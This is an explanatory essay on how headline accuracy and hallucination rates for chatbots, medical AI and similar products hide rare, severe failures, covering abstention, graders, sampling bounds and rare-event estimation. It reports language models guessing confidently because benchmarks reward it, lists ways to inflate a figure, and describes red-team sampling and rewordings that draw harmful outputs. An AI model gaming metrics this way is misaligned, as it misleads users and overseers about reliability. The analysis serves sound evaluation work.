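# What overall accuracy figures for AI products leave out about rare and serious failures

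## How an accuracy figure is put together

An accuracy figure is any single published number for how often an AI product is right or wrong, such as "91% accurate" or "fewer than one error in 100,000". Such figures exist for chatbots, AI Overviews (the AI-written answers Google shows above some search results), software that looks for disease on scans, and driverless cars. A "hallucination rate" is also an accuracy figure. It measures how often a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, states something plausible and false.

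Products with excellent accuracy figures still produce failures bad enough to reach the news, and this can happen even when the figures are correct. A service that gives a million answers a day and errs once in 100,000 gives ten wrong answers a day. Its error rate is the same whether those ten are misspelt street names or wrong drug doses. A wrong dose would be a tail failure, meaning one that is serious when it happens and either rare in overall use or confined to a rare kind of case.

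The publisher of an accuracy figure decides which cases to sample, what unit to count, what to divide by, who judges correctness, how to treat cases where the system declines to answer, and how much weight to give each error. These decisions determine how many rare and serious failures can occur without showing in the figure, and readers can't infer them from the figure alone.

### The decisions behind the number

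Checking every answer from a large product is impractical, so an accuracy figure starts from a sample. If the sample includes each kind of request in proportion to how often users make it, the result is a query-weighted rate, and common requests dominate it. For a hard-case test, the tester picks cases because the system is likely to fail on them. If someone is trying to cause the failure, the test is adversarial. The same product can score 99% on a query-weighted sample and 60% on a hard-case test in the same week, and both figures can be correct.

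Many accuracy figures for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that well-known benchmarks lean towards common knowledge because their makers took questions from exams and Wikipedia-style trivia. Local history and niche technical specifications barely appear. It is also unclear which questions a benchmark score is meant to cover. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the listed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two percentages may be similar, but the one for the wider population is more uncertain, and two models can differ reliably on the listed questions but not on the wider population.

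*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) includes two requirements for test data among the conditions for inferring a model's accuracy beyond the test from its score. The data must be independent of the model, which rules out questions it trained on, and there must be enough of it. Rare failures require a lot of data. Even when a test finds no failures, the result has an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate that remains plausible (usually at 95% confidence). With a small sample, that bound is well above zero.

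An accuracy figure also depends on whether a checker marks each answer as a whole or each claim in it, since a chatbot's answer may contain one claim or thirty. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both measures for eight legal question-answering systems that look up passages of law before writing. In the best system's 149 answers to questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, 1.5% of claims lacked support in the law or contradicted it, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one such claim. An average answer held about 18 claims, any of which could make the answer faulty, and half of the 30 faulty answers had exactly one bad claim.

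The unit of counting can change which system looks better. In the same study, a system built on GPT-4 made bad claims at a lower rate than one built on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model (2.9% against 4.7%). But more of the GPT-4 system's answers contained a bad claim (30.9% against 21.5%), because it made more than twice as many claims per answer. Overall ratings track errors even more loosely. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical answers had both an accuracy score from 1 to 3 and error marks for each section. Most answers with the highest possible average score still had at least one section marked as an error.

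Every such figure depends on dividing the number of failures by a denominator, which may be the number of answers, claims, users, alerts, faces scanned or miles. For products that search for something uncommon, the base rate also matters, which is how common the thing is among all the cases examined. If one scan in 1,000 shows a tumour, software that never reports a tumour is right 99.9% of the time.

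With language models the trouble over denominators comes mostly from abstention, the system's declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. Here are the same results under five formulas that researchers use:

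| Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Right answers ÷ questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

At least two of the bottom three rows are called "hallucination rate". *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions. It also requires accuracy among answered questions to be reported with coverage, the share of questions that the model answered at all. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by the number of questions that the model failed to get right. It reports 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its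 high setting. These figures add up to more than 100% because the 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that the model failed to get right, so wrong answers made up about 49% of the total. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instead uses the term for answering when the system should have abstained.

Outputs that nobody can score raise a similar problem. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, counts a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a multiple-choice study, does the same for its ordinary accuracy score, but leaves unreadable answers out of the percentages for questions from which the researchers had removed the correct option. Either rule is defensible, but the choice can change the result a lot. In one test in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*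 (2026), 116 of 150 items were correct denials with no factual claims to check. The hallucination rate was 15.5% on the 34 factual answers, but would be about 3.5% over all 150 items if the denials were counted as zeros.

o4-mini comes out ahead on plain accuracy despite being wrong three times out of four, because "I don't know" scores zero and a guess can only help. OpenAI gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tried a simple remedy on SimpleQA, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.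 With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. Accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who picked versions by accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

Counting correct abstentions as accurate can give a high score to a system that refuses too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* counts both correct answers and correct abstentions as accurate, and one of its tests consists of 100 items on which abstaining is always correct. A system that refused everything would score 100% on that test. To address this problem, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) counts false abstentions separately from appropriate ones. *CliniCARE-Bench* likewise reports separate rates for answering too readily and holding back too often.

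An accuracy figure depends on a grader, the person or model that decides whether each output was right and how bad any error was. Automatic grading, often by another language model, is increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It is consistent and can handle large volumes, but it makes mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 instances that an automatic verifier had flagged. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were errors by the verifier, and the rest were mismatches between sources or between versions of the guidelines, so the raw count was more than double the true one. Graders can also miss errors, and Kalai and colleagues warn that a model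 grader may accept a confident bluff as correct.

The choice of grader may matter more than one would expect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that whether two benchmarks used the same model as judge predicted the similarity of their results better than whether they were supposed to measure the same concept. A grader also needs a rule for what counts as an error. Das and colleagues report a strict version of their rates that counts only claims the law contradicts, not those that are merely unsupported, and the best system's GDPR figures then drop to 0.9% of claims and 10.7% of answers. On the French civil-law questions, several strict rates exceed the broad ones, which should be impossible for a subset of the same errors, so the strict rates deserve some caution. A score of zero can also have different causes. *Accuracy Hides How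 Language Models Fail* (2026) separates wrong answers from outputs that hit a length limit before reaching a final answer, which a longer limit can sometimes fix.

Most accuracy figures give every error the same weight. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* with the question of how many planets the solar system has. When each claim is scored separately, a long reply that says "nine" and then describes the planets correctly scores almost as well as one that correctly says "eight". They built a set of 6,733 queries, had a model falsify the key fact in each answer, and found that a standard claim-by-claim score fell by only about 5 to 7%.

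The alternative is severity weighting, which counts each error in proportion to the harm it does or could do. For example, an invented expansion of an acronym is less serious than an invented capacity limit for an elevator, as Kalai and colleagues point out. The simplest version is a flat penalty, where a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right under a penalty of 1, or more than 90% under a penalty of 9. Under a penalty of 1, the SimpleQA results above become −4 per 100 questions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini, which reverses their order on accuracy. A flat penalty still penalizes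 the acronym and elevator errors equally. Distinguishing them requires a separate severity scale, such as the one *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) applies to open-weight models.

### From slices to one number

A slice is a defined subset of cases, such as health questions or one group of people, for which someone reports a separate rate. Overall accuracy follows from the slices by a weighted sum:

overall accuracy = sum over all slices of (share of use × accuracy in that slice)

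In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers in a week. Most are routine, some are unusual, and a few concern medical emergencies.

| Slice | Answers | Share of use | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990,000 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 4,950 |
| Unusual | 9,000 | 0.9% | 20% | 1,800 |
| Medical emergency | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.685% | 6,850 |

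The query-weighted accuracy is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.009 × 0.80 + 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.99315, or 99.3%. The plain average of the three slices, which counts each equally, is 89.8%. One in 10 emergency answers is wrong, which is 1 in 10,000 of all answers. If an error in an emergency has a weight of 100 and any other error a weight of 1, emergencies contribute 10,000 points of harm per million answers and everything else contributes 6,750. About 60% of the weighted harm then comes from 0.1% of use.

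All of these numbers are correct, but they are useful to different people. The 99.3% is useful to a typical user, because their next question is almost certainly routine, and to a planner who needs to know that about 6,850 wrong answers are coming next week. For someone asking about chest pain, the 10% is the relevant figure, because the other 999,000 answers have no bearing on their question. The same is true for anyone whose case resembles those in a hard-case test.

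The plain average doesn't match any user's experience, because nobody divides their questions equally among the three groups. It is useful because it moves when results for a small group get worse. *CliniCARE-Bench* weights its verdict types equally in one of its scores for this reason, and two rare verdicts that matter for safety then count as much as the common ones. Weights can also be a matter of judgement. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines four benchmarks with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, calls the result illustrative, and reports results under other weights. The harm figure in the example also needs to be called illustrative and shown under other weights. It could help a developer decide what to fix first, but the emergencies' 60% share depends on the weight of 100. Their share falls to about 13% with a weight of 10 and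 rises to about 94% with a weight of 1,000.

Someone also has to think of a slice before its rate can be measured. Badhe and colleagues describe "hidden stratification", where a system does well overall but consistently fails on a subset that nobody reports separately, such as a rare but aggressive cancer in a set of medical images. Software can search for weak subsets automatically, a task that *BehaviorBox* (2025) calls slice finding. But among thousands of possible subsets, a few will look terrible by chance. One search in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) found a subset, defined by three conditions, with a 93% error rate, and the paper treats such finds as candidates that still need confirmation.

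### Choices that raise the figure without improving the product

Several of the decisions above can raise the headline accuracy figure without making the product any better for users. The examples below use the invented assistant, which starts at 99.3% accuracy.

- Count claims instead of answers. If every answer holds ten claims and each wrong answer contains one wrong claim, the assistant is 99.9% accurate.
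- Add easy traffic. A second million routine questions with the same error rate brings the figure to 99.4%, and the 100 wrong emergency answers are all still there.
- Decline hard questions and divide by the questions answered. Refusing everything unusual gives 99.5%, and costs 7,200 people a correct answer.
- Where abstentions count as errors, do the reverse and guess every time. Some guesses will be right, and the extra wrong answers cost nothing.
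- Drop unreadable or incomplete outputs. If 2,000 of the wrong answers fall under that heading, leaving them out also gives 99.5%.
- Use a more lenient grader or a narrower definition of error. Passing a third of the wrong answers as "partly right" has about the same effect.
- Test on questions that the model met in training. The score can then rise as far as memory will carry it.
- Fix cheap errors and let expensive ones grow. If the routine error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4% while the emergency rate doubles to 20%, the headline improves to 99.4%. With emergency errors weighing 100, total harm rises by about half.

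## What the mathematics of averages and rare events allows

Even an honest accuracy figure, based on a fair sample and careful grading, leaves much unknown about a product's failures. Arithmetic can put a limit on how badly the product could be doing on one kind of question, and show how many cases someone must check before ruling out a rare failure. The formulas are mostly old and short, and their assumptions need more attention than the algebra.

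### How bad one slice can be

Call overall accuracy A, and let one slice make up a share w of use. The slice does worst when every error falls inside it. Errors are 1 − A of all cases, so they would then be (1 − A)/w of the slice, and accuracy in the slice can be as low as

1 − (1 − A)/w

or zero if that is negative. At 91% overall, a slice with 9% of use could be wrong every time. The table gives the lowest possible accuracy for other combinations.

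| Overall accuracy | Slice with 20% of use | 9% of use | 1% of use | 0.1% of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 88.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 90% | 0% |
| 99.999% | 99.995% | 99.989% | 99.9% | 99% |

The formula works only if A and w describe the same cases, counted in the same way, so it can't combine A from a benchmark with w from a company's traffic logs. It also treats A as exact, but a figure of 91% from a random sample of 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

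This is a worst case rather than a forecast, since errors are rarely so concentrated. A second published figure can lower the limit considerably. Suppose the company with 91% accuracy also reports a 10% error rate on ordinary questions, which make up 80% of use. Those questions account for 8 of the 9 points of error, leaving 1 point for everything else. A slice outside the ordinary questions that makes up 9% of use can therefore be wrong at most 11% of the time.

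### Why users can fare worse than a benchmark average

A benchmark average can differ from users' experience even when every topic's score is correct. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. Answers are reliable near a pylon, but between pylons the system has to interpolate, and its answers are less reliable where the gap is wider.

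Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. Counting each span once gives an average of 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If safety requires an average span under 6 metres, the bridge meets the limit only when each span is counted once. Statisticians call this difference between the two averages the inspection paradox.

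The general result is

experienced gap = mean gap × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 and CV is 0.6, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the pylons stand at random, CV is 1 and the experienced gap averages exactly twice the mean gap. In Gans's model the expected squared error grows in proportion to the gap, so users' average error is also twice what a benchmark with one question per gap would find. More pylons don't change the ratio. Doubling their number gives spans of 1 and 4 metres, with a mean of 2.5 and an experienced average of 3.4.

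The model is theoretical, and it measures squared distance from the right answer rather than the share of wrong answers. Its most important assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. If people mostly ask about well-covered topics, which seems likely when those topics are popular, the effect can reverse. With 90% of steps on the 2-metre spans, the walker's average would be 2.6 metres, well below the engineer's 5.

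The model distinguishes an average over topics from an average over use. A truly query-weighted rate samples from use, so it already counts each long span as often as users' queries fall within it. Doubling such a rate because of Gans's result would therefore be a mistake. The slice bound still applies to it.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a tester checks n cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing software that learned to act by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90% confidence and finds that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5%.

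For large n, the 95% bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests that try to draw harmful outputs from a model, including AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Clean cases needed to rule it out | Chance that 520 cases show no failure |
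|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Pieces Technologies claimed that its clinical software made severe errors at a rate of under 1 in 100,000. Supporting such a claim takes about 300,000 graded cases without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 cases, and two raise it to about 630,000. Even a product with a true rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than the claim, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 cases, and so of failing this test. Similar arithmetic, with miles instead of cases, determines how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are safe.

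Finding zero failures both before and after a change also doesn't show whether the change helped. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, retrained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid a coding mistake that can leak secrets through timing. A sample of 2,000 outputs from each version typically contains no such mistake. That result puts both rates below about 0.15% but doesn't show which is lower. It took a few hundred thousand outputs to confirm by counting that the retraining had helped.

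The rule of three depends on independent cases, but cases in test sets often aren't independent. Writers produce many questions from one template, and a model that handles one of them tends to handle the others. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 cases per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300,000 cases are equivalent to about 88,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3.4 in 100,000. Kaur considers this correction an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

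*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at one task are not independent trials. It also warns that a reported "0%" may not mean zero failures if the developer gives no denominator or rounding rule. Kaur illustrates the problem with Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. That gives a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. Nobody can work out the rate per response, because Anthropic didn't publish the number of harmful responses.

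Finally, the bound covers only the kinds of cases in the test. Kaur compared two test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Passing such a test without a failure puts no limit on failures in ordinary use unless someone can show that performance on the test is related to performance in ordinary use. The difference is partly deliberate, though, because these tests are meant to imitate attackers.

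### When the grader makes more errors than the product

So far we have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs. If 10 in a million outputs contain a severe error and the grader catches all 10, it also raises about 10,000 false flags. Only about one flag in 1,000 is real, and the reported rate of severe errors is about 1% when the true rate is 0.001%.

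In general,

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true error rate, s is the share of real errors that the grader catches, and f is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. One could in principle solve this for p. But with rare errors that requires an extremely precise value of f. If f is really 1.1% and the tester believes it is 1%, the mistake alone is worth 1,000 flags per million outputs, a hundred times the number of severe errors.

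The rule of three also limits how small f can be shown to be. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes an evaluator that raised no false alarms on 20 components with nothing to find, yet the upper bound on its false-alarm rate was still 13.9%. A finer breakdown into 54 cases, again with no false alarms, lowered the bound only to 5.4%.

People can recheck every flag and remove nearly all the false ones. Checking about 10,000 flags is a lot of work, but far less than checking a million outputs. Rechecking doesn't find the severe errors that the grader missed, which lower the reported rate. A grader that catches half of all severe errors and never raises a false flag would give a reported rate of 5 in a million instead of 10. To look for missed errors, someone could check a random sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs. Even if all were fine, the upper bound on the rate of missed errors would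 be 1 in 1,000, so there could still be nearly 1,000 among the million outputs.

A clean test is also weaker evidence when the grader misses some failures. Supporting a claim of under 1 failure in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean cases if the grader catches every failure, about 375,000 if it catches 80%, and 600,000 if it catches half. Some evidence suggests that monitoring of products in use misses many failures. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 53% of 36 publicly documented failures as silent, meaning that the operator's measurements looked normal while the system was failing. The sample is small and contains only failures that became public, so the percentage may not hold more widely.

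### From errors per answer to errors per user

If errors are independent and each use has error probability p, the chance of at least one error in k uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 100 uses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, someone who asks ten questions a day has about a 3.6% chance of encountering at least one error in a year. Among a million such users, about 36,000 would encounter at least one.

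Multiplying 1% by 100 gives an average of one error, but some users will have two or three and others none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

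When errors are correlated, the average error rate can stay the same while fewer users encounter them. Suppose 10% of users ask about a subject on which the system is wrong 10% of the time, and it is always right for everyone else. The overall error rate is still 1%. After 100 uses each, about 10% of users have met an error, compared with 63% if errors were independent and equally likely for everyone. Each affected user has had ten errors on average. In the extreme case, 1% of users get only wrong answers and everyone else gets only right ones. The error rate per answer is the same in all these cases, so a publisher would also need to report the number of affected users to distinguish them.

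Correlation also matters when someone checks an answer by asking again. Kalai and colleagues tried this double-answer check on SimpleQA. It removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not mistakes that the model makes both times.

Asking a model the same thing many times can also reveal failures that a single answer would miss. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

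These increases probably include some grader error, because another model judged the answers. If that judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never drew a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The experiment does show that one answer per question is a poor basis for calling a model safe, but its count of dangerous requests is less reliable.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

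Importance sampling is meant to avoid the huge samples that direct counting requires. It draws cases from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a bad output has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the real model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Each time it appears in the altered model's samples, it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, the ratio of the two probabilities. If it appears 100 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate for the real model is 100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

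In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) altered the inputs in this way to try to estimate how often tiny models of one to four layers would produce a particular token (a word or part of one). The true rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling beat an approach that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. Each method had about 65,000 runs of the model, and the researchers checked the estimates against about 4 billion random samples.

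Importance sampling can still give a false estimate of zero if its search never finds an input that triggers the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens with the rarest outputs, while the best of the earlier methods based on internal activity tends to overestimate. They conclude that the right choice depends on which error is worse. For a safety audit, the overestimate may well be preferable, since a false zero could lead auditors to believe that the failure never occurs.

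Newer methods estimate how often a model will fail on a given prompt. Angell and colleagues made harmful outputs more likely by adjusting a model's internal activity, and matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between a model before and after safety training to exaggerate the earlier, less safe behaviour until failures are common. They measure that failure rate and use it to calculate what the rate would be without the exaggeration. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates obtained by direct counting, and the method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled outputs. It requires the word-by-word probabilities of both versions, which a developer has but an outside customer usually doesn't.

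Another approach, splitting, reaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the cases that reach each of five stages pass it, the probability of passing all five is 1 in 100,000, and no single stage is hard to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, direct more of their sampling to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Their method works on the original model without extra training, but it needs access to the model's internals.

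*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of excessively long responses. Its method needs only prompts and responses, so the study could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The search moved in stages towards prompts that produced longer and longer responses, and it yielded probabilities from as few as 200 evaluations. Length suits this method because a response can be partway to being too long. It is less clear what would count as partway to a wrong drug dose. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and the paper says the results aren't estimates of how common such responses are in actual use.

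In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top score often rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment.

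In an invented example, 1 test query in 100 scores above −2.6, which means a failure probability above about 1 in 700,000. One in 1,000 scores above −1.5, which means a failure probability above about 1.1%. The score rises by 1.1 when queries become ten times rarer, so extending the line gives −0.4 for 1 query in 10,000 and 0.7 for 1 in 100,000, or failure probabilities of 22% and 61%. A test of 1,000 queries might produce no failures, yet the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 would contain a query on which the model fails more often than not.

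Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, with queries that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of the single worst query, made from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low. They also found that the combined risk over many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure.

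A factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to worry, but it is too coarse to support a published claim of under 1 in 100,000. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and attackers have good reason to change theirs. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Most of them measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

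Small changes in wording may be a bigger problem for all estimates tied to particular prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, the worst of the 25 versions raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about 1 in a million to 19%. That result isn't typical, but real users will supply far more than 25 wordings.

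All of these methods require a definition of the failure in advance and some way to recognise it. They can quantify a danger that has already been identified, but they are not designed to discover others.

### Checking the tail by sampling where it matters

Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark with at most 100,000 independent cases can't provide even modest evidence of safety against failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. This limit applies only to tests that sample everything at the same rate. When the dangerous cases belong to a known subset, an auditor can still test for rare failures by sampling that subset.

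Wrong answers in medical emergencies make up 1 in 10,000 of the invented assistant's answers. An auditor who samples all answers at random therefore needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one of these errors. An auditor who samples only emergencies, where 1 answer in 10 is wrong, needs 29 for the same chance.

Sampling only emergency answers reduces the number needed just as much when the goal is to show that a rate is low. Suppose the developer fixes the problem and claims that wrong emergency answers are now under 1 in 100,000 of all answers. Since emergencies are 1 in 1,000 answers, the claim holds if fewer than 1% of emergency answers are wrong. Showing this takes 299 emergency answers without a failure, which doctors could realistically grade, compared with 299,572 answers drawn at random.

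The auditor has to find the emergencies first, and software used to select them will make mistakes. If it catches every emergency but also selects 1% of everything else, only about 1 in 11 of the selected requests is a real emergency. Someone then has to sort through about 3,300 requests to find 299, which is still manageable. Missed emergencies are a more serious problem, because they may be the oddly worded ones that the assistant also gets wrong. The auditor also needs a reliable figure for emergencies' share of use. If they were really 0.3% of use, the same 299 clean answers would support only the weaker claim of 3 in 100,000.

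The number of cases needed grows with the number of slices. A hundred slices at 299 cases each require about 30,000 cases, a tenth of the random sample. With that many tests, some bad slices will pass by luck. If all hundred had a 1% failure rate, about five would show no failures.

Using skilled attackers can reduce the number of tests needed even further. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The percentages are made up, and real ones are hard to get because they require trying the campaign on models already known to be unsafe and on models known to be safe. Kaur says that laboratories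 almost never report the success rate against unsafe models.

Random sampling still limits what an auditor can show about failures that nobody has thought of. An auditor with 299 clean emergency answers and 3,000 clean answers drawn at random could conclude that wrong emergency answers make up less than 1 in 100,000 of all answers, but only that other severe errors make up less than about 1 in 1,000.

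## Error rates that model developers publish about their own chatbots

A chatbot's developer can see what users ask, which outside testers usually can't. It can sample ordinary conversations at random, search for the few in which a bad reply would do the most harm, or build a test from cases that earlier models handled badly. Developers publish error rates from all three methods, and the rates for a single model can range from under 2% to nearly 90%.

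### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million weekly users, that would be 70,000 people in the first group and 150,000 in the second, with some in both.

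The user figure for psychosis and mania is seven times the message figure because one worrying message is enough to count a user for the whole week. Suppose 100,000 people each send 30 messages that week. Then 70 of them show signs of psychosis or mania in 300 of the 3 million messages, or about four messages each. OpenAI's suicide figures can't be compared this way because the message figure, 0.05%, includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

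OpenAI calls these figures its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially. Small differences in method have a large effect on estimates of anything this rare.

These percentages are not failure rates, because a person who shows signs of mania may still get an excellent reply. OpenAI tested the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and used an automated grader to check whether the replies met its written standards. It also estimated the change in real traffic and had clinicians compare the new version with an older model, GPT-4o.

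| Area | Compliance on hard cases, old and new GPT-5 | Resulting fall in failures | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

All the measurements show an improvement, which is decent evidence that the update helped. The size of the improvement varies between them, partly because the clinicians used a different baseline.

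The 92% comes from test conversations that OpenAI picked because they were likely to produce bad replies. The failure rate in ordinary conversations with users who show signs of psychosis is therefore probably below 8%, although the test can only include situations that OpenAI knew to look for. The 8% and the 0.01% of messages describe different sets of conversations, so it would be a mistake to multiply them and conclude that 8 messages in a million go wrong.

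OpenAI estimated that inadequate replies in real traffic fell by 65%, but didn't publish the rates before and after. The failure rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 100 of every million messages were of the kind being measured, the first would leave 7 inadequate replies per million messages and the second about one per 3 million. OpenAI also defines failure as a response that does "not fully comply" with its standards, which puts a slightly clumsy reply in the same category as a dangerous one.

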